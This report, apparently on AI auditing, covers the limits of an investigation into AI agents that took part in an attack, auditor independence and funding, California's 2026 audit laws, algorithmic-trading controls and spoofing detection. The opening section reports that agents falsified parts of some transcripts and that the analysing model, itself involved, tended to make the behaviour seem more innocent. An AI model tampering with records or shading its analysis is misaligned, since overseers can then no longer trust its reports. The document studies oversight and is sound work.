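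Several things remained uncertain:

- The records were incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used.
- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found no large-scale tampering but couldn't rule it out.
- OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model, so the investigators couldn't run tests on it.
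- The investigators had to trust much of the AI agents' analysis, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The agents made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

The AI agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and so made the behaviour seem more innocent than it was. They noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it. A model from another developer would have been more independent, though it might have shared some of the same weaknesses.

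The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, which didn't include how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation covering such root causes could take weeks or months.

### Conclusion and publication

An auditor should make clear how much of a conclusion depends on trusting the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At level 1, the best that auditors currently achieve, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading companies, the auditor gets more confidential information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. At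 level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

The Hugging Face investigation shows what the higher levels would require. OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. But OpenAI had selected the data, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and found that few relevant agents were missing. To rule out deception, they would have needed to check the data against records that OpenAI couldn't alter.

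The auditor needs the developer's permission to publish what it found. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report contained over 100. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but METR would risk its reputation by saying it falsely. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

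Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in the audit report but not influence its conclusions. The public might get a shortened report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. Auditors would state the assumptions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stop being true, for example when the company retrains the model. Continuous automatic monitoring could detect such changes between audits.

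### Who pays the auditors

Evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) put each leading AI company's capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion. They propose that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, and estimate that this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. A company would still spend 2,000 times as much on new data centres and equipment as on outside assessment, but $10 million would pay for 25 times as much computation as METR used in the Hugging Face investigation.

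Under their plan, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company couldn't reward a lenient one with more work. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. METR already refuses payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it still needs access and computing credits from them. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. The fund wouldn't remove this pressure unless companies also had to grant access to whichever assessors it chose.

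Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, so they can follow a model's development instead of arriving two weeks before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR reports that the companies' press releases didn't mention this possible conflict of interest. Evaluators who spend years among the people they are checking may also come to share their assumptions, and Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating assessors for a similar reason.

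### Should governments license private auditors?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market of licensed private regulators in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, has since promoted a similar plan. Under Fathom's plan, the government would set the level of safety AI systems must achieve and license private organisations to verify it. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these organisations and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. An organisation whose clients failed to meet the standard could lose its licence.

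The main argument for private verifiers is that governments can set safety goals but may lack the expertise to test models that change every few months. Private verifiers could specialise in testing and compete to find better methods. Freedman also thinks separate verifiers would protect technical findings from political pressure.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl says he thinks a market for AI verification would reward leniency. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating it wanted could go to a competitor. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, whereas the penalties for leniency came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI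 verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. He adds that while the buyer of a building wants it to be fireproof, some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a failure could fall on other people.

One remedy is to assign verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve testing. But verifiers could still compete if the government tested them on collections of models with planted flaws, such as AuditBench, and gave more work to those that found more flaws. This would reward verifiers for finding problems instead of pleasing the developer. The government would have to keep the test models secret. It would also have to include harmless models, because the sandbagging exercise showed how easily auditors can accuse the wrong model. A verifier that did well on these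 tests could still miss kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

### The law in December 2026

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require developers to have one.

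California's AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits in the state. They may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Anyone who had significant responsibility at the developer for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before working on it as an auditor. The audit report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, and how to fix any problems. A later order from Governor Newsom gives the state until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

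SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must demonstrate expertise in AI risks. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit under this law is relevant but not conclusive, and courts will have to decide what that means in practice. This protection is vaguer than the one Fathom proposed, so developers have a weaker incentive to volunteer.

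Newsom's order also set up a group of four experts, including Hadfield, and he released the group's recommendations on 18 November. The group proposes that the state set basic safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that weren't independent or competent enough. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the group wants the state to consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them, which would answer Scholl's main objection. The recommendations aren't law, and legislators couldn't propose bills to enact them until 7 December.

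At the federal level, the main commitment is a voluntary accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. They promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would legally require testing. According to NPR, Europe's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

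Supporters and critics of mandatory audits disagree about how companies would respond. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements would stop companies from testing their models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

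## How does financial regulation make firms control their trading algorithms?

Financial regulators, like auditors of AI models, oversee firms that know their own systems far better than outsiders and change them often. Regulators in Europe and the US therefore make each firm control its own algorithms, rather than verify most trading strategies themselves. Each firm must test its algorithms, limit the orders they can send, monitor them while they run and be able to stop them. Regulators fine firms whose controls fail.

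*Algorithmic trading* is trading in which a computer decides at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The EU regulates it mainly through Article 17 of MiFID II, its directive on financial markets. The article requires firms to have effective risk controls, and lets regulators demand a description of a firm's strategies, limits and tests. Firms don't need a regulator's approval for each new algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements. They have applied since January 2018, and the UK kept them as domestic law after leaving the EU.

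### One algorithm under the European rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, expects firms to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms. According to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), many firms' inventories describe each algorithm's intended behaviour and name its owner, its approved operators and the markets it trades in. An inventory also helps a firm trace every order to the algorithm that sent it, which the regulatory technical standard RTS 6 requires.

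RTS 6 then requires the firm to test the algorithm to ensure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of the exchanges it uses, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. Some of these requirements can be checked much more precisely than others. A *conformance test* checks whether the algorithm interacts correctly with an exchange's order-matching system and processes its data properly. The exchange's technical rules are exact, so the firm can compare each message with them. But "unintended" behaviour is too vague to test for until the firm writes down what it intends the algorithm to do.

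To test the algorithm under stress, the firm runs it in a simulated market, separate from its live systems. Some firms invent scenarios and others replay past crises. In a replay, the recorded prices don't respond to the algorithm's orders, so the test can show that the algorithm would have lost money in a crash, but not whether it would have made the crash worse. A simulator in which other traders respond to the orders can test for this, but its designers have to guess how real traders would respond.

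A person chosen by senior management must authorise the algorithm before the firm uses it. The firm must also limit the number of assets the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. For example, the firm might start by trading one company's shares on one exchange and holding at most 50 of them, then raise the limits as it gains confidence. The firms in the FCA's review generally deployed algorithms slowly and in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

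Every order then has to pass the firm's *pre-trade controls*, which are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market. RTS 6 lists five main kinds. The limits in the last column are invented examples for the market maker:

| Control | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders at prices outside a set range | More than 5% from the last trade |
| Maximum order value | Orders for too much money | More than $25,000 |
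| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many units | More than 200 units |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | More than 100 messages a second |
| Repeated execution throttle | A strategy that repeats too many times | More than 500 executions before a designated person re-enables it |

The controls overlap, but all of them are needed. An order for 200 shares priced at $5,000 each passes the volume limit, although it is worth $1 million. The message limit may stop an algorithm that sends thousands of small orders, each of which passes every other check. Together, the controls limit the damage bad prices can do, without anyone having to judge the prices.

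RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

While the algorithm runs, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it. The firm's systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. At an average of 43 orders a second, the market maker could send 215 more orders in that time. The firm must also compare its own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others. This gives the monitor data that don't come from the algorithm, which is one condition for reliable monitoring.

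If something goes wrong, the kill function must be able to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also have arrangements for managing its remaining positions and be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and governance against the rules. The risk management function writes a report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies it finds. As part of this assessment, it must test its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

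This stress test is exact and repeatable, but a quiet half-year makes it easier to pass. If the recent peak was 2 million messages, a system could pass at 4 million and still fail in a crisis that produced 10 million. A system can also handle the messages quickly while making bad trades.

When a firm substantially changes an algorithm, it must test and approve the algorithm again. It must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The firm therefore does most of the checking itself. The regulator can examine the records and question the staff, but it doesn't need to understand the strategy well enough to rebuild it.

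### The American rules

The closest US equivalent for shares is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers access. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name that bypassed the broker's controls. A fault in a customer's software could create trades that the broker had to pay for.

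US brokers now have to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than rely on the customer's. RTS 6 has a similar requirement for firms that give clients electronic access to an exchange. Under the US rule, the broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

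The rule focuses more on the final check before orders reach the market than on how firms develop algorithms. It lacks RTS 6's detailed requirements for simulation and staged deployment, though a broker could hardly have effective controls without some testing.

Another SEC rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), covers the systems that traders depend on. The SEC adopted it in 2014 for exchanges, clearing agencies and some large alternative trading venues, among others. These organisations must test their systems' capacity, plan for failures, maintain backups, review their systems every year and report significant problems to the SEC. The rule doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it wouldn't have applied to Knight Capital, the trading firm whose failure in 2012 became the best-known case under the Market Access Rule.

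### The dispute over source code

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required many firms to register, test their algorithms and control their orders. Firms would also have had to keep their source code and its history available for inspection by the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena.

Code can reveal a programmer's intent in a way that order records can't, but trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable property. They objected that the government should have to justify each demand for code, as it does with a subpoena, and that hackers could steal the code from the government's computers, then copy a firm's strategy or learn how to trade against it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became the agency's chairman, also opposed access without a subpoena.

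In 2016, the CFTC proposed a compromise that would have let it demand source code either by subpoena or by a special request approved by the commissioners. The approval requirement would have guarded against casual inspection, but opponents still objected to the CFTC obtaining code without a subpoena. The CFTC never adopted the rule and withdrew it in 2020.

In December 2020, it adopted three broader principles for futures exchanges instead:

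1. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce market disruptions and system anomalies linked to electronic trading.
2. They must put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls for the same purpose.
3. They must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions, including their causes and what is being done about them.

The principles avoid the risks of collecting source code, but they leave much to each exchange's judgement, and a firm's orders alone may not reveal what caused a disruption.

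Access to source code also has limits. An investigator who read a firm's approved code might learn little about a fault caused by one computer running a different version, as happened at Knight Capital.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for orders from small investors. Knight had changed its order router so that its customers could take part. The router divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market.

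According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the new code reused a flag (an on/off marker in an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, the firm moved the code that counted how much of a parent order had already traded, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

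In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work. When the market opened, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The first came almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, when no damage had yet been done. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

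After the market opened, staff struggled to find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't intended to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

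Dividing the loss by the duration gives

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute,

or about $170,000 per second. At that rate, a shutdown after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and a shutdown after ten minutes to about $100 million. Even the five seconds that RTS 6 now allows for an alert would have cost about $850,000. These figures are only rough, because the trading wasn't perfectly steady and part of the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of its positions.

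An automatic position limit could have blocked the orders faster than Knight's staff could. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these unwanted positions, but hadn't linked the limit to a control that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion of long and short positions had built up evenly over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Another simple check would have compared the total of the child orders with the parent order.

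The Market Access Rule already applied to Knight. The firm had reviewed its controls, but according to the SEC's order, the review mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. Such a review can easily fail to notice that a needed control is missing. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The accident cost the firm nearly 40 times as much, so the penalty probably gave it little extra reason to avoid another accident.

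### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader was entering the basket in PTE, an order management system, according to Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs*. The trader typed 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

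The order then met several controls:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
| Sent to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped 57% of the basket, but the rest was still more than 3,000 times the intended size. Citigroup had no *hard block* (a limit the trader couldn't override) that would have rejected the whole basket. A pop-up displayed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and didn't have to read any of them. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reports that poor design let the trader override the pop-up.

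The FCA notes that the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Citigroup could therefore cancel the order after selling less than 1% of the amount sent to the algorithm, though this was 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. The sales contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, especially in the Nordic countries. The algorithm sold slowly for trading reasons, but this also gave people some time to notice the mistake. The firm's real-time monitoring was too slow for them to make good use of that time.

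A much simpler control could have prevented the accident. If the trading desk never had a legitimate reason to sell more than $5 billion of shares at once, a hard limit at that amount would have rejected the basket without affecting normal business. To set such a limit, the firm only has to know what its desk normally does. The algorithm was carrying out incorrect instructions, and the FCA (2024) stresses in its formal notice that order management systems need robust controls before they create orders in an algorithm.

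The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and major investment firms, separately fined it £33,880,000 in its *Final Notice* (2024), bringing the total to about £61.6 million. The failings in Citigroup's systems and controls ran from April 2018 to May 2022, according to FIN (2024), a financial news site, so the case went beyond one person's typing mistake. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

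Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* concludes that screens for both traders and monitoring staff should link the orders when one instruction produces hundreds of them. Otherwise, someone might release some of them without realising that they are part of a much larger mistake.

### ESMA's attempt to make the rules more precise

After the Nordic fall in prices, European regulators examined how firms were using pre-trade controls. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices differed and weren't always robust, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the work of national regulators. The briefing is guidance and doesn't create new legal duties.

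Some of the guidance deals with the kinds of mistake Knight and Citigroup made. ESMA says firms must have hard blocks, which neither a trader nor the whole trading desk may override or get around by slicing a large order into smaller ones. It also strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader at a lower threshold. A trader may override a soft block, preferably only through a deliberate step such as re-entering the order details.

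ESMA also expects firms to limit both parent and child orders, and to check that child orders don't add up to more than their parent. A firm that only limited each child order to 1,000 units could still send 1,000 of them and trade a million units. This check would have addressed the central fault at Knight, where each child order could be small while the total kept growing.

ESMA also expects firms to test the controls themselves before use, after major changes and after incidents that suggest they may not work. Firms should record how often each control blocks an order and use these figures to review its settings. A control that never blocks an order may have a sensible limit or a useless one, so a firm would also need test orders to find out whether the control can block a bad order.

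#### What counts as a strategy

RTS 6 requires firms to test their trading strategies but doesn't define "strategy". A firm that makes markets in 200 shares on five exchanges could call all of this one strategy, and might then test only a few combinations of share and exchange. If it instead called each combination a separate strategy, it would have 1,000 strategies, and a regulator would have trouble comparing them with another firm's.

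ESMA defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that uses one or more algorithms to pursue a defined trading objective. A strategy must produce observable behaviour, and the firm must be able to test it and distinguish it from other strategies. This makes it easier for supervisors to link a harmful pattern of orders to the strategy that caused it. Firms still have some discretion, because they can define "market making in European shares" as one objective or divide it by country.

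ESMA explains that trading still counts as algorithmic, and so falls under the rules, if a computer determines part of an order and a trader then approves it. Otherwise a firm could avoid the controls by adding an approval button that someone presses without checking the order.

#### When a change requires another test

ESMA calls a change material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Examples include changes to how the algorithm sets prices or quantities, a new market, a new data supplier, or different thresholds for its risk controls. Material changes require fresh testing, so a firm that takes an algorithm to a new exchange must test it again, even if it has run for years on another.

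Many small changes can also add up to a large one. If a firm raises an algorithm's typical order size by 5% every week, each increase may seem minor, but after 26 weeks the orders will be about 3.6 times as large. ESMA warns firms to manage this risk. One way is to compare each new version with the last fully tested version, not only with last week's.

The cost of checking depends largely on the definition of a material change. If a firm retests after every adjustment, its testing costs grow with the number of adjustments. A narrow definition reduces the cost but may leave a harmful change untested. The FCA found that some UK firms look for changes that staff should have labelled material but didn't, and some require a senior manager to approve all changes, even minor ones.

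#### Algorithms from another company

A firm that buys an algorithm is still responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA says the firm must understand and control the algorithm's design, testing and operation well enough to demonstrate compliance to its regulator. The firm's contract with the supplier should give it access to test documents and records, and let it suspend trading without asking the supplier.

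Suppliers may be as reluctant to give this access as AI developers are to give access to outside auditors. If the customer can't meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA accepts a contractual promise that the supplier will meet it, but the customer remains legally responsible. The customer should still help set the pre-trade controls, because the supplier may not know how much risk the customer can bear.

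A small firm may be able to check a supplier's order limits by sending test orders, but lack both the staff and the information to judge the supplier's simulations. The rule keeps someone legally accountable, which is useful after a failure, but it doesn't give the firm the expertise to judge those simulations.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's review of August 2025 examined how ten firms that trade with their own money were following the rules. The FCA read their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, requested further data and met with firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied these at an internal gateway, which stopped any order that broke a limit from leaving the firm. Self-assessments had also improved since a similar review in 2018.

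The areas where firms were weaker required more judgement. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders. At some firms, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others, they knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it properly, and some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls.

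Simulation testing also varied. Some firms devoted a lot of expertise to it and quickly added new market crises to their test data. Others ran unsophisticated tests or tests that didn't seem to cover a wide range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed the algorithm. A few self-assessments left out entire parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing or training for compliance staff.

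This pattern is unsurprising, because a good simulation, unlike an order limit, requires someone to imagine how the strategy could fail. Compliance staff who can't do this depend on the developers whose work they are checking. The review covered only ten firms, and the FCA doesn't report running their algorithms itself, so the review is better evidence about the firms' procedures than about how often their algorithms fail.

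The FCA gave each firm feedback. It also required attestations from two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a formal statement from a firm that it has made or will make the necessary improvements. By September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests to firms as part of its continuing work on these controls. This method takes the regulator far less work than a technical audit would, but it relies heavily on what the firms report.

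### Changes since the review

The recent documents from the FCA and ESMA explain existing rules without adding new ones. The FCA still includes algorithmic trading controls among the key areas for banks in the 2 November 2026 update of *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reports that the FCA issued the warning after failures that had left monitoring gaps undetected and given banks unintended trading positions.

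In the US, the SEC proposed in 2023 to extend Regulation SCI's testing and reporting requirements to the largest brokers' systems. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The Bank of England and its partners are examining whether markets need new safeguards that could limit or stop trading across more than one firm if faulty AI models caused a crash, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. A firm's own kill function can cancel only that firm's orders, so it can't stop a fall in prices caused by many firms selling at once, even if each firm is within its limits.

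## How do exchanges and regulators detect abuse in automated markets?

A spoofer can manipulate a market without sending any order that breaks a pre-trade limit. The abuse is in the pattern of several orders, so a checker has to look for it in the records afterwards. *Market surveillance* means searching orders and trades for manipulation and other abuse. Trading firms, exchanges and regulators all do some of it, and each has different records.

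### From order message to proof

Suppose a trader posts a small genuine order to buy, posts a large sell order to push the price down, and cancels the large order once the small one has traded. Catching and punishing this takes eight steps:

| Step | Who does it | What it involves in a spoofing case |
|---|---|---|
| Collect order messages | Brokers, trading firms and exchanges | Record every new, changed, executed and cancelled order |
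| Align clocks | Brokers, trading firms and exchanges | Show that the cancellation came after the small order traded |
| Link accounts | Each firm or exchange for its own records, regulators across markets | Show that one trader sent both orders |
| Run alert rules | Firms, exchanges and regulators | Flag sequences that look like spoofing |
| Review alerts | Analysts at the same organisations | Look for an innocent explanation |
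| Report a suspicion | Firms and exchanges | Send the orders and the reasons for suspicion to the regulator |
| Investigate | Exchanges and regulators | Obtain emails, code and testimony |
| Prove the case | Regulators or prosecutors | Convince a tribunal or court |

Records of completed trades are not enough to detect spoofing, because the spoofer's large order never trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that electronic blue sheets, the older US system for requesting data from brokers, cover only executed trades, so investigators need other data to look into spoofing.

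Small clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events. US rules let brokers' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. Suppose one broker records the small order's execution at 20 milliseconds past ten o'clock, and another records the large order's cancellation at 60 milliseconds past. If the first clock was 50 milliseconds slow and the second 50 milliseconds fast, the cancellation came 60 milliseconds before the execution, although the records show it 40 milliseconds after. European rules allow high-frequency traders an error of only a tenth of a millisecond.

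A trader can also use two brokers so that neither sees the whole pattern of trades. US shares and options trade on 29 exchanges and about 40 alternative venues, and hundreds of dealers trade directly with customers, according to Asquith (2026), an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers. Someone has to combine records from these sources before an alert rule can find a pattern that spans several of them.

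A simple rule for spoofing might look at how often a trader places orders on both sides of the market, one at least five times as large as the other, trades the smaller one, and cancels the larger one within a second. It might flag anyone who does this at least 20 times in a day. An analyst then reviews each alert. In the EU and the UK, a firm or exchange that reasonably suspects abuse must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay, even if it can't prove abuse. In the US, brokers send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury, while exchanges and FINRA can discipline their own members or refer a case to the government.

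### Why honest traders set off alerts

An honest market maker and a spoofer can both leave records of a buy order trading and a sell order disappearing a few milliseconds later. Suppose the honest market maker bids 99.98 and asks 100.02, and its bid executes. It now holds more than it wants, and the price may be about to fall, so it cancels its sell order at 100.02 and posts a new one at 100.00.

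Investigators may be able to distinguish the two by using the rest of the record. The market maker's orders were about the same size, and it replaced the cancelled order with one that was more likely to trade. But a rule that flagged traders merely for cancelling most of their orders would catch nearly every market maker. If a firm quotes at ten prices on each side, a single price move can lead it to cancel all 20 orders before any of them trade.

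Even strict rules can produce more alerts than people can read. The six filters that Brogaard and colleagues applied to 127 Canadian stocks found about 16,000 suspected spoofing orders a day. At ten minutes per order, reviewing them would take about 2,700 hours of work a day, or about 340 analysts. Checking only the roughly 635 successful attempts would take 13 analysts, but failed attempts are also illegal. Grouping the orders by trader would reduce the work, since an analyst could judge a whole day's pattern at once.

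Regulators and exchanges rarely publish how many alerts they get, how many turn out to be false, or how many people review them. Their detection rates are even harder to determine, because nobody knows how much abuse they miss.

### Does machine learning help?

A model trained on past cases might find patterns that simple rules miss, or learn which alerts are usually harmless. In 2014, Koosha Golmohammadi, Osmar Zaiane and David Diaz tested several learning methods on stocks that had been manipulated in 2003. The best method detected 89% of the manipulated cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Because manipulation is rare, almost all the alerts in daily use would be false.

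Newer methods may do much better, and FINRA has said that it uses deep learning to look for manipulation. But the improvement is hard to measure because confirmed cases are scarce and include only the abuse that somebody caught. A model trained on them may miss the same kinds of abuse as the old rules. It may still seem excellent if it is tested on alerts from those rules, because the test contains none of the abuse they missed.

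A fairer test would run the old and new systems on the same later data, with known violations planted in it. Analysts would review both the alerts, without being told which system had raised them, and a random sample of cases that neither system had flagged. Fewer alerts alone would not show that the new system was better, because it could be missing more violations.

Machine learning may be more useful for deciding which alerts people should read first. Those people still have to understand the trading, but the FCA found that compliance staff at some firms knew too little about algorithms to challenge the traders. A high model score is also weak evidence of what a trader intended.

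### Proving what the trader intended

An analyst needs only a suspicion to report a trader, but proving spoofing under US law requires showing that the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. In 2015, Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A trader could have an innocent reason for cancelling large orders more often, but prosecutors also had testimony from the programmer who built Coscia's software. He told the jury that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

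The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts less weight on intent. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, though a trader may have a defence if the reasons were legitimate and the conduct was an accepted market practice. A regulator can therefore fine a trader without proving intent, although criminal cases generally require it. The regulator still has to show that the signal was misleading, which isn't simple because honest traders also cancel most of their orders.

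### The flash crash and Navinder Sarao

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell 600 points in five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Futures trader charged for alleged role in 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015). Explaining the crash took much longer:

| Event | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' preliminary report | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
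| Regulators' final report | 30 September 2010 | Nearly 5 months |
| Criminal complaint against Sarao | 11 February 2015 | 4 years and 9 months |
| Sarao's arrest | 21 April 2015 | Nearly 5 years |
| Sarao's guilty plea | 9 November 2016 | 6 years and 6 months |

The final report took about 7,000 times as long to produce as the crash lasted. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summarised its findings as "there was no one culprit". *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes markets that were already nervous and short of buyers when one institution used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The shock then spread as traders who profit from price differences moved to other markets.

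The report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, who traded the same kind of contract, a future on the S&P 500 share index, from his home in London. According to FIA (2015), a futures industry group, US authorities alleged that he had used modified commercial trading software to create a false impression of supply and demand. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015), citing the complaint, reported that the software kept moving his large sell orders so that they stayed several price steps above the best offer. This pattern helps distinguish the alleged conduct from market making, because an honest market maker usually moves its orders in the hope of trading.

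Sarao made $879,018 on the day of the crash, according to the complaint as reported by Fortune (2015). He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and admitted manipulating the market from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014, almost four years after the crash (Justice Department, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). He did not plead guilty to causing the crash, and researchers disagree about how much he contributed to it.

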